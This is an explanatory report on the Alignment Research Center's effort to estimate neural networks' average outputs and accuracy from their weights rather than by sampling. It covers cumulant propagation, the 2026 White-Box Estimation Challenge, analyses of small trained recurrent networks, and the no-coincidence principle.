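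ARC estimates the average output of random networks with a method called cumulant propagation. It starts from the input distribution, calculates an approximate description of the first layer's activations, uses that to describe the second layer's, and continues to the output without running the network on any input. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that, in wide enough networks, this method has a smaller error than random sampling for the same amount of computation.

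### Means, covariances and higher cumulants

A cumulant measures how a group of quantities vary together, beyond what smaller groups already account for. The first cumulant of an activation is its mean. The second cumulant of two activations is their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, and the covariance of an activation with itself is its variance. The third cumulant of three activations is the average product of their three deviations. From the fourth order on, there is something to subtract. For four quantities with mean zero,

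κ(X, Y, Z, W) = E[XYZW] − E[XY]E[ZW] − E[XZ]E[YW] − E[XW]E[YZ],

where E stands for the average. If some members of a group are independent of the rest, the group's cumulant is zero. For Gaussian quantities, every cumulant from the third order on is zero. Setting an untracked cumulant to zero is therefore a form of the presumption of independence.

Each layer of the network has two steps. In the linear step, neuron i computes zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, and the cumulants follow exactly:

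mean of zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × (mean of xⱼ)

covariance of zᵢ and zₖ = Σⱼ Σₗ Wᵢⱼ Wₖₗ × (covariance of xⱼ and xₗ).

A third cumulant works the same way, with three weights in each term.

The ReLU step needs an approximation. The simplest is to treat each zᵢ as Gaussian with the mean μ and standard deviation σ just calculated. The average of ReLU(zᵢ) is then

μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t and φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t.

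In the two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is a standard Gaussian, the linear step gives x and −x, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is −1. ReLU(x) has mean φ(0) ≈ 0.399, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Its square has mean 1/2, so its variance is about 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. ReLU(−x) has the same mean and variance. Adding the two means gives about 0.798, the correct average output.

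If the two neurons were independent, the variance of the output would be the sum of their variances, 0.341 + 0.341, or about 0.68. But they are never both positive on the same input, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Adding twice the covariance gives 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is the true variance.

The variance affects the mean one layer later. Suppose another neuron subtracts 1 from this output and applies ReLU. Its input has mean −0.202, and the formula above gives a different average output for each variance.

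| What the estimate includes | Estimated average of the last neuron |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, with the first two neurons presumed independent | 0.238 |
| Their covariance as well | 0.153 |
| The third cumulant of their sum as well | 0.165 |
| True value | 0.167 |

The second estimate is still off because the absolute value of x is skewed, with a third cumulant of 0.218, while a Gaussian's third cumulant is zero. The correction is one sixth of the third cumulant times the third derivative of the Gaussian estimate with respect to μ. That derivative is 0.348 here, so the correction adds 0.013.

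This example is easy because the covariance after the ReLU step is known exactly. In general, Wu and colleagues write it as a series in s, the covariance before the step:

(1/1!) × c₁c₂ × s + (1/2!) × d₁d₂ × s² + …

For ReLU, c is the probability that the neuron is active and d is the height of its Gaussian curve at zero. With s = −1, the terms are −0.250, +0.080, 0, +0.007 and so on, and their sum approaches −0.159. The algorithm that tracks means and covariances keeps only the first term, which would be a poor approximation here. In a random network of width n, however, two neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n. At width 256 that is 1/16, so the second term is about 2% of the first.

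The shortcut fails when a neuron is paired with itself, because s is then its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The first term gives 0.25 for the variance of ReLU(x) instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these cases separately, using powers of the activation function. If K, the highest order tracked, is odd, they also track one number that summarizes the repeated-neuron part of the next order. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

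### Which orders to keep

A layer of width 256 has 256 means, about 33,000 distinct covariances, 2.8 million third cumulants and 183 million fourth cumulants. Wu and colleagues choose K, the highest order they track, according to the accuracy they need. They show that the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, so tracking one more order divides the error by roughly n. Sampling needs nᴷ runs to reach the same error.

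For K of 3 or more, they also store the highest-order cumulants in factorized form, which reduces the computation by a factor of n without changing the answer. The table leaves out constants that depend on K and on the number of layers.

| Highest order K | Cost, in runs of the network | Cost in factorized form | Random samples needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | same | n |
| 2 | n | same | n² |
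| 3 | n² | n | n³ |
| 4 | n³ | n² | n⁴ |

These constants are sizeable. For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the factorized algorithm with K = 3 took about as much computation as 5,695 runs, or 22 times the width.

The theorem behind these figures guarantees that the basic algorithm matches sampling, up to a constant, and that the factorized one is faster by a factor of n. This guaranteed gain is smaller than the table suggests because the target accuracy may be slightly higher than one order can achieve. For example, if the squared error has to be slightly below 1/n², the factorized algorithm needs K = 3, which takes about as much compute as n runs, while sampling needs about n² runs.

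The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 2/n, and the inputs are Gaussian.
- The number of layers is fixed while the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the researchers believe that they could extend the proof to it.
- The target error may shrink no faster than some power of 1/n, and the gain of a factor of n requires a squared error of order 1/n² or less.
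- The guarantee concerns the squared error averaged over random weights, so the error may be large for particular weights.

The estimator still has to work out each network's average output separately. The expected output over all random networks is zero, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be positive as negative, but this doesn't determine any one network's average.

### Experiments with widths and depths

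Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five sets of random weights for each configuration. They used averages over about 17 billion random inputs as the true values and measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications.

In networks of width 256, the factorized algorithms were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when K was 4 or more. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

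The method estimates rare outputs particularly well. When the last step checked whether a value exceeded 3, the K = 3 algorithm's error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with the same amount of computation.

The method's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling's error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more orders can make the estimate worse, because the untracked terms are no longer small. Nobody has shown how to match sampling on a network of fixed width as the required error shrinks toward zero.

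The advantage also depends on whether one measures FLOPs or running time. Wu and colleagues count FLOPs, nearly all of which come from matrix multiplication, which computers do efficiently. When compared by running time, their algorithms often do worse than sampling, and they attribute this to their unoptimized code.

They also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradient descent on an estimate of the loss. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the guarantees cover only random weights, and the weights stop being random during training.

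### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC had solved a simpler problem first. *Competing with sampling* describes how to estimate the probability that a random vector x has a nonnegative dot product with each of k given random vectors. Each condition restricts x to a half-space, one side of a plane through the origin, so the probability measures how much the k half-spaces overlap. If the conditions were independent, the probability would be 1/2ᵏ.

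The algorithm takes one vector at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates whether x has met all the conditions so far. A small case shows how this works. Only the direction of x matters, so we can draw its entries from the standard Gaussian distribution. Let the two given vectors, v₁ and v₂, have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1. The best straight-line approximation to "v₁ · x is nonnegative" is

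1/2 + (v₁ · x)/√(2π).

Multiplying this by the second condition and averaging gives 1/4 + 0.1/(2π), or 0.26592. The exact probability is 0.26594, against 0.25 under independence. A larger compute budget allows polynomials of higher degree. ARC uses the highest degree d for which nᵈ is at most the number of samples the same budget would allow.

The same approach can estimate the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, and the share of TRUE/FALSE assignments that satisfy a random logical formula made of an AND of clauses, each an OR of k randomly chosen variables or their negations. These methods rely on the symmetry of the random vectors, clauses or entries. ARC had no general solution for half-spaces drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution, in which some directions can be more likely than others, or for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

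The problem is also unsolved for networks that apply the same weights repeatedly, such as recurrent neural networks. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, so even random ones are much more likely to contain interesting structure by accident. *Competing with sampling* suggests that solving this case could be major progress toward the general principle.

### A trained second layer

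ARC's first serious attempt at handling trained weights used a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights stay random and only the second layer's are trained. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may be high-order ones. For example, if a trained network outputs 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise, the first four cumulants of its output are about 0.1, 1, 10 and 93, so dropping the higher-order ones loses the most important information.

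The proposed method rewrites the network, before its final activation function, as a polynomial in the inputs. It stores the coefficients in one table for each degree, and each cumulant of the output is then an infinite sum of products of table entries. The tables serve as the advice, and they fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples to be matched. ARC believes an algorithm could build them alongside training.

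The only unsolved step is adding up the infinite sum. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. For less extreme widths, ARC had only a partial solution in late 2025 and was looking for ways to recognize products too small to matter. The plan is for a setting in which most of the weights are still random, and ARC warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

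### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to the public through a contest run with AIcrowd, a platform for AI competitions. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said that its methods break down as networks get deeper and that it was very confident others could improve them. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. It also encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to see how far the models get on a research problem with a clear score.

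AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets out the task. An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of every neuron, and only the last layer counts toward the ranking. In Phase 1, the score for each network was

(squared error in the last layer) × (share of the compute budget used, counted as at least 0.1),

and lower is better. If a program exceeds its budget, the grader replaces its answer with zeros.

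| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Budget in FLOPs | Budget in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² | about 65,500 |

The prizes total more than $150,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists $50,000 for that phase and $100,000 for Phase 2, with top prizes of $25,000 and $50,000. A fifth of each phase's money goes to the best algorithmic contribution, for which entrants must explain their method in writing.

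AIcrowd had not announced final results for either phase by early October 2026. It was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries privately, so the public leaderboard is provisional. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the participant marius_binner had pointed out an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested that it was fitted to the public set. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the final public rescore removed two entries from the top of the leaderboard whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain.

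Most contestants also didn't publish their methods. An earlier version of the census, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a participant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions beat his own and that nearly all of these were undocumented. The best methods may therefore be unpublished.

The leading published entries ran the network on a fixed set of carefully chosen inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such entry. Team Puffi entered a method of this kind with an added correction, and a purely mechanistic method based on cumulants.

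| Phase 1 method | Error in last layer (× 10⁻⁷) | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen inputs with a correction (Team Puffi) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Chosen inputs (skye_nygaard) | 2.4 | 1.55 |
| Random sampling with the full budget | about 6.5 | about 6.5 |
| Compressed cumulants (Team Puffi) | 26.6 | 16.5 |

At 32 layers, the published mechanistic method did worse than ordinary sampling, and ARC's own algorithm did worse still. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, skibidi toilet (2026) measured an error of 72 × 10⁻⁷ for ARC's algorithm, which used three times the entire budget. According to the earlier census, an error in a layer's mean passes to the next layer at nearly full size, so errors accumulate. Successive doublings of depth multiplied the K = 3 error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, whereas the conjectured formula predicts a factor of 8 each time. Tracking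 fourth cumulants at 32 layers needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory.

Team Puffi's cumulant entry replaced the full set of fourth cumulants with at most four patterns per layer, whose strengths the team fitted on 160 public networks. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's K = 3 algorithm and 48% lower than that of K = 4, and it used about 1/200 as much compute as K = 4.

### Are well-chosen inputs mechanistic?

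The chosen-input methods use the fact that the contest's networks add no constants in any layer, so doubling the input doubles every activation. The average output over Gaussian inputs is therefore the average length of the input times the average output over all inputs of length 1. The two-neuron network has only two inputs of length 1, +1 and −1. The output is 1 for both, and the average length of x is 0.798, so two runs give the exact answer.

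The leading entries use up to 66,048 directions in the 256-dimensional input space: 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. The sets are as evenly spread as possible, since any two directions from different sets have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16. Averaging over these directions gives the exact answer for every polynomial of degree 5 or less. The version by skibidi toilet also calculates the first layer's means and the second layer's variances exactly from the weights, and it skips neurons that rarely fire in a small pilot run. It scored 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ on 100 new networks.

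ARC's informal rule allows a mechanistic method to run the network on selected inputs, but not to assume without a reason that the unexamined inputs behave the same way. The two-neuron calculation passes because the weights show that two runs determine the output on every other input. The 256-input version passes only in part. By one estimate, about 36% of the output's variance comes from components of degree 5 or less, which the chosen directions average exactly. The method treats the remaining 64% much as sampling does, relying on the errors to cancel, and its error falls in proportion to the number of inputs.

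These entries therefore look closer to sampling than to deduction. Like ordinary sampling, they would work just as well on a network whose weights someone had disguised, as long as it still had no constants. skibidi toilet calls the entry a sampling method with chosen locations, and AIcrowd described the best Phase 1 methods as variations on sampling. The exact calculations for the first two layers are mechanistic, but they only make the sampling more accurate.

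Team Puffi's leading entry is harder to classify. It calculates the average activations in layer 9 mechanistically and compares them with the averages over its chosen inputs. The difference shows how unrepresentative those inputs are for this network, and a fitted formula converts it into a correction for the last layer. The correction lowered the error by 17.6%, so the deduction does contribute, but most of the estimate still comes from running the network.

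The contest has not refuted ARC's expectation about the best possible algorithm, since it tested only algorithms participants devised in about two months. Some evidence also suggests that choosing better inputs can bring little further improvement. Another participant, kaileh57, proved that for an idealized, infinitely wide network of this depth, no fixed set of 66,048 inputs with nonnegative weights can improve on the standard set by more than 0.024%. Further gains would have to come from runs that take less computation or from methods that use the particular network's weights.

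Phase 2 favors cumulants more than Phase 1 did. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organizers made the network wider and shallower to make such methods more competitive, though they still expect its 16 layers to be a challenge. The ratio of depth to width is an eighth of its Phase 1 value, so the conjectured error for K = 3 is 512 times smaller, while sampling with a budget of about 65,000 runs is no more accurate than before. A win for cumulants would confirm that they suit wide, shallow networks, but not that they work well on deep ones. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and according to a participant's forum post, the winners will be announced on 15 November.

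## Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The contest uses random networks because methods for trained ones are, in AIcrowd's words, "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard". ARC had already released some trained networks to practice on in AlgZoo, a collection that Hilton described in January 2026. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it worked on at length has 432, and ARC failed to understand it.

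ARC thinks researchers who want full explanations have spent too much effort on partial accounts of enormous models and too little on complete accounts of slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model fully should first be able to explain a network with a few hundred parameters fairly easily. Explaining a network here means giving a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. Training minimized a loss, with a small penalty on large weights, but ARC estimates accuracy instead because it is closely related to the loss.

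### The task and the recurrence

ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, the right answer is position 3. A recurrent network reads the list one number at a time and keeps a hidden state, a short list of activations that it updates after each number using the same weights every time. With d hidden neurons and a list of n numbers, the network has three weight matrices:

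- U, with d entries, carries the current number into the hidden neurons.
- V, with d × d entries, carries the previous hidden state into the new one.
- W, with n × d entries, turns the last hidden state into a score for each position.

The hidden state h starts at zero, and the network computes

hₜ = ReLU(V hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ) for t = 1, …, n, and then scores = W hₙ.

The network's answer is the position with the highest score. The network has d + d² + nd parameters. ARC measures its accuracy on lists of independent standard Gaussian numbers. ARC studied three of these networks closely, and for each list length it also built a more accurate network by hand.

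| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

### Ten parameters and six regions

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network is right if it scores position 1 higher when x₂ > x₁ and position 2 higher when x₁ > x₂. ARC measured an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000 and can explain that figure from the weights.

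ARC first rescaled the two neurons, P and N, so that their input weights were exactly +1 and −1. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. After the network reads the first number, x₁, P holds ReLU(x₁) and N holds ReLU(−x₁), the same pair that computes the absolute value in the two-neuron network.

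In the trained network, each neuron then receives a negative contribution from its own previous value and a positive one from the other's. Write −p and −s for the weights of P and N on themselves, q for the weight from N to P, and r for the weight from P to N. ARC found that p and s are at most 1 and that q and r are at least 1. If x₁ is positive, only P was active after the first number, so after the second

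P = ReLU(x₂ − p x₁) and N = ReLU(r x₁ − x₂).

If x₁ is negative, only N was active, and

P = ReLU(x₂ − q x₁) and N = ReLU(s x₁ − x₂).

Because of the signs of the output weights, P raises the score of position 1 relative to position 2, and N lowers it. The score of position 2 minus the score of position 1 is therefore B × N − A × P, where A and B are positive numbers computed from the output weights.

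Each of the two cases splits into three regions of the plane with axes x₁ and x₂, depending on which neurons are active at the end. Suppose x₁ is positive:

- If x₂ is above r x₁, only P is active, and the network chooses position 1. This is correct, because r is at least 1 and so x₂ is larger than x₁.
- If x₂ is below p x₁, only N is active, and the network chooses position 2. This is correct too, because p is at most 1.
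- If x₂ lies between p x₁ and r x₁, both neurons are active, and the difference in scores is (Ap + Br) x₁ − (A + B) x₂.

The same happens when x₁ is negative, which makes six regions in all. The network can go wrong only in the two regions where both neurons are active, which contain the line x₁ = x₂. In these regions, it compares the two numbers correctly if the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

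A mismatch of that size tilts the boundary between the network's two answers away from the line x₁ = x₂ by about 2⁻¹² radians in each of the two regions. The network errs only inside these two thin wedges. The Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction, so the probability of landing in a wedge is its angle divided by the full circle:

error rate ≈ (2 × 2⁻¹²) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

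This agrees closely with the measured rate. Even the cruder estimate of 100% accuracy is off by only 1 part in 13,000, and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reliably do better. ARC could have made its estimate almost exact by computing the four coefficients in the two regions instead of checking that they roughly agree.

The analysis also shows that the remaining errors disappear if p, q, r and s are all exactly 1 and the output weights are all +1 or −1. P then holds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and N holds ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whatever the sign of x₁.

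### The 40 bits

ARC's calculation was nearly exact and leaves almost no surprise, so the total comes from the facts that ARC had to check:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in V is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| Agreement to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the two regions with both neurons active | 22 |
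| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks this matches the bits of optimization because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to reach such a low error rate. It is therefore relatively comfortable claiming a full understanding.

The count could be reduced to 34 bits. The four comparisons in the third row follow from the facts in the second, because a p below 1 makes Ap smaller than A, and the other three regions work the same way. The four output weights matter only through A and B, so two signs are enough. The near-equality still accounts for 22 of the 34 bits, and it is also the part that training most clearly had to supply. But nobody has measured how many bits of optimization the training applied, so the match between that number and the count rests on ARC's judgment.

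### Why checking every region stops working

ARC describes its analysis of the 10-parameter network as "brute force" because, after a little preparation, the analysis goes through the regions one at a time. ARC wouldn't accept the same method as a full understanding of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and a recurrent network gets one layer deeper with each number in its input list.

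The two-neuron network has two regions after the first number and six after the second. If each further number also tripled the count, a two-neuron network that read ten numbers would have 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 regions. It would have only 26 weights, which take up 832 bits at 32 bits each, and the bits of optimization cannot exceed that. An explanation that used one bit per region would be about 47 times that limit. The number of weights grows slowly as the list gets longer because the network reuses U and V at every step, so a region-by-region explanation would soon take far more space than the network.

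The 432-parameter network applies ReLU 160 times, 16 times for each of the ten numbers in its input list. Such lists can produce far fewer than the 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons, but the number they can produce still grows exponentially with the length of the list.

The number of regions is also an obstacle to computation, whereas sampling needs at most 10,000 runs to estimate any network's accuracy to within half a percentage point, however many regions there are. Each region's probability also becomes harder to compute. With two inputs, it is an angle divided by 2π, but with ten inputs, the region is a cone in ten-dimensional space, whose probability generally has no simple formula.

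### Thirty-two parameters

ARC already considered a purely brute-force explanation inadequate for the network with four neurons and three input numbers. It reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, which are changes to the input or the neurons that leave the network's behavior almost the same.

The hand-built network for two numbers has an exact symmetry. Changing the sign of both inputs swaps the values of P and N, so the three regions with negative x₁ are mirror images of the three with positive x₁, and the results for one set can be copied to the other. A trained network has this symmetry only roughly, to the extent that p is close to s, q to r and A to B. Copying then halves the calculation and the bits for the regions, but it introduces a small error and requires extra work to check that the weights match. Lists of three numbers have a similar symmetry in the task itself, because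 the second-largest of three numbers is also the second-smallest, so changing every sign leaves its position the same.

ARC produced two mechanistic estimates for the 32-parameter network, which use different amounts of compute depending on which approximate symmetries they exploit. An estimate for a single network might be close by luck, so to compare the method with sampling, ARC added random noise to the weights, applied the method to each noisy copy, and averaged the squared errors. The method roughly matched the accuracy of sampling for the same compute.

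ARC is less sure that it has fully understood this network. The number of bits in the explanation is uncertain, because how many bits an approximate symmetry adds depends on how closely the weights would be expected to match by default. Nobody knows how many bits of optimization went into a network that is right 98.5% of the time, either.

The hand-built network for three numbers, which ARC credits to correspondence with Michael Sklar, is wrong on about one in 10,000 lists. The trained network is wrong about 150 times as often. Knowing a good algorithm for the task is therefore not enough to estimate the trained network's accuracy, because the estimate has to account for that network's particular imperfections.

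### Running maximums in the 432-parameter network

With 16 neurons and ten input numbers, the network is too large to analyze by brute force. ARC's method for random networks isn't an obvious substitute, because it works best when a network is much wider than it is deep. ARC also has no solution for networks that reuse their weights, even random ones. So ARC looked for recognizable features in the hidden state, much as interpretability researchers do in larger models.

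After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turn out to form an almost isolated circuit, because the weights into them from the other 14 neurons are close to zero. The remaining weights are close to whole numbers. To a good approximation,

new neuron 2 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(xₜ − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4).

Let mₜ be the running maximum, the largest of 0 and the first t numbers. Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to mₜ. Both start at zero, and m₀ = 0. Suppose they add up to mₜ₋₁ just before the network reads xₜ. Neuron 2 then becomes mₜ₋₁, the previous maximum. Neuron 4 becomes ReLU(xₜ − mₜ₋₁). Since ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, this equals mₜ − mₜ₋₁, the amount by which xₜ raised the maximum. The new sum is mₜ, so the two neurons add up to the running maximum at every step.

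Three more neurons build on these two, each with a weight of −1 on the current number:

new neuron 7 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4 − xₜ)

new neuron 6 = ReLU(old neuron 2 − xₜ)

new neuron 1 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4 + old neuron 6 − old neuron 7 − xₜ).

By the same identity, neuron 7 holds mₜ − xₜ, the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 uses only neuron 2, which has not yet taken in the previous number, so neuron 6 holds the maximum of all numbers so far except the previous one, minus the latest number. Neuron 1 uses the difference between neurons 6 and 7 to replace the full maximum with one that skips that number, which is third from the end a step later. For the list 0.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, the idealized weights give these values.

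| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Adding the last number, 0.3, back to the neurons' final values gives 2.0 for neuron 7, which is the overall maximum. Neuron 6 gives the maximum without 1.2, which is still 2.0. Neuron 1 gives the maximum without 2.0, which is 1.2. Because neuron 1's value is lower, the number it skipped must be the largest, and the second-largest must be 1.2.

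ARC calls these leave-one-out maximums. It extended the idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten and is right 99% of the time. That network would have 726 parameters, compared with 432 in the trained one. The 22-neuron network's remaining errors may come largely from the 0 inside each maximum. If fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, the second-largest is negative and the maximum returns 0 instead. This happens for 11 of the 1,024 combinations of signs, or 1.1% of lists.

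ARC gives three reasons why its analysis of the trained network stops there:

- It used the near-zero weights of five neurons, but most of the other 11 have dense connections, so they offer no small circuits to separate out.
- It could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.
- It treated weights near 0 or 1 as if they were exactly 0 or 1 without tracking the resulting error, which grows as the neurons become more complex.

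The missing error term matters most for estimating accuracy. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of lists and the hand-built one on 1%, so most of the trained network's mistakes must come from its departures from the ideal version. ARC had explained part of the algorithm but could not calculate how often it fails.

ARC expects that a good estimate would have to combine this search for features with the approach it used on the smaller networks, which was to exploit symmetries and then use brute force. It also expects that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis, and regards the hand analysis mainly as a warm-up for developing such algorithms. In January 2026 it posed the 432-parameter network as a public challenge and said that matching sampling on it would be a major research breakthrough.

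Sampling is hard to beat on such a small network. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to match that accuracy with similar compute, on average over noisy copies of the network. ARC says that averaging over networks trained from different random starting weights would be a better test but would take more compute, and it supplied five more networks of the same size for this purpose.

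### Attempts by readers

Two readers who took up the challenge posted their progress below ARC's announcement. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a simple formula that predicts their input from the recurrent weights, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the number of steps since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader acknowledged that the analysis was far from complete by ARC's standards. It explained only partly how the weights produce the pattern, left out most of the other neurons, and did not show how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

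The other reader, Keane, looked at the whole network and found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy. Replacing every number except the two largest with zero made the network 100% accurate and its workings easier to see. The hidden state then traces a spiral over the steps, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. Keane calls this a "phase wheel". A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

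Someone replied asking Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large number arrives and found that the pattern is quite stable. Once the pattern is known, each ReLU either passes its input through or sets it to zero, so several steps reduce to a single matrix. Keane computed a separate matrix for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers. Ten positions give 90 ordered pairs, far fewer cases than checking every region.

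This is the most promising attempt readers posted, because it derives the network's behavior from its weights and avoids the exponential growth. But it covers only lists in which the other eight numbers are zero, and the network makes no mistakes on those. Its 4.7% error rate on ordinary lists must come from the numbers that the simplification removes. An accuracy estimate of 100% based on this attempt would be 4.7 points too high, and sampling typically gets that close after about 20 runs. Keane gave no estimate and was unsure whether the attempt followed the brief.

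So neither reader attempted the comparison ARC asked for. The formula for the four neurons came from fitting observed activations, which is inductive reasoning. Keane's matrices are closer to what ARC wants, but they would need to include the eight smaller numbers, perhaps as noise whose size and correlations are calculated from the weights.

Later in 2026, Christiano wrote in the discussion below *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone for us". He added that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", and that he didn't think any other approach in mechanistic interpretability could handle them either. He seems to be applying a stricter standard than ARC did in January, when it claimed to have fully understood the 10-parameter network. He was probably referring to methods that could eventually scale to the largest models, whereas ARC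 had explained the two smallest networks by hand.

In August 2026 another commenter replied to Christiano, claiming to have solved the 432-parameter network. The evidence is a summary that the commenter had a language model write about a private code repository called ATLAS. According to the summary, ATLAS computes the network's accuracy exactly from its weights as 0.953019, the same as the sampled value. The summary also attributes every error to two numbers of neighboring rank that are too close together for the network to separate.

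An exact match to six digits is a reason for caution. An independent random sample would need well over 100 billion runs to measure the accuracy that precisely. The two figures would match exactly if both came from the same set of sampled lists, with each error sorted into a category. Any wrong answer can be assigned to some pair of neighboring ranks, so these categories would add up to the total error rate even if they did not explain it.

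The summary may describe a real calculation from the weights, but it omits both things ARC's test measures, which are how much compute the calculation takes and how well it does on noisy copies of the network. The claim remains unverified because the repository isn't public. The commenter said it was private because the tool could be misused, and offered to show it to members of ARC.

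## Whether explanations exist and can be found

ARC worked at length on the 432-parameter network and could not explain it. Either the network's accuracy has no explanation, or ARC has not found it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he believes is very likely true. The second, which he considers much riskier, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. For a neural network, finding the phenomenon means training the network.

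### The no-coincidence principle

The first bet is a form of the no-coincidence principle, the belief that every surprising regularity in a formal system has a structural reason. Timothy Gowers proposed it to account for mathematicians' confidence in statements that nobody has proved. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) illustrates it with π. Suppose 11% of the decimal digits were 3s, instead of the expected 10%. In the first million digits, chance typically moves the share by about 0.03 percentage points, so an excess of a whole point would be an extraordinary coincidence. If Gowers is right, someone could explain to a mathematician why 3 should be more common, though not necessarily with a proof.

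Chebyshev's bias is a real regularity of this kind. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. The heuristic reason is that the two remainders come out even when the count also includes squares of primes at half weight. Squares of odd numbers always leave remainder 1, so more of the primes themselves should leave remainder 3. Mathematicians can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture.

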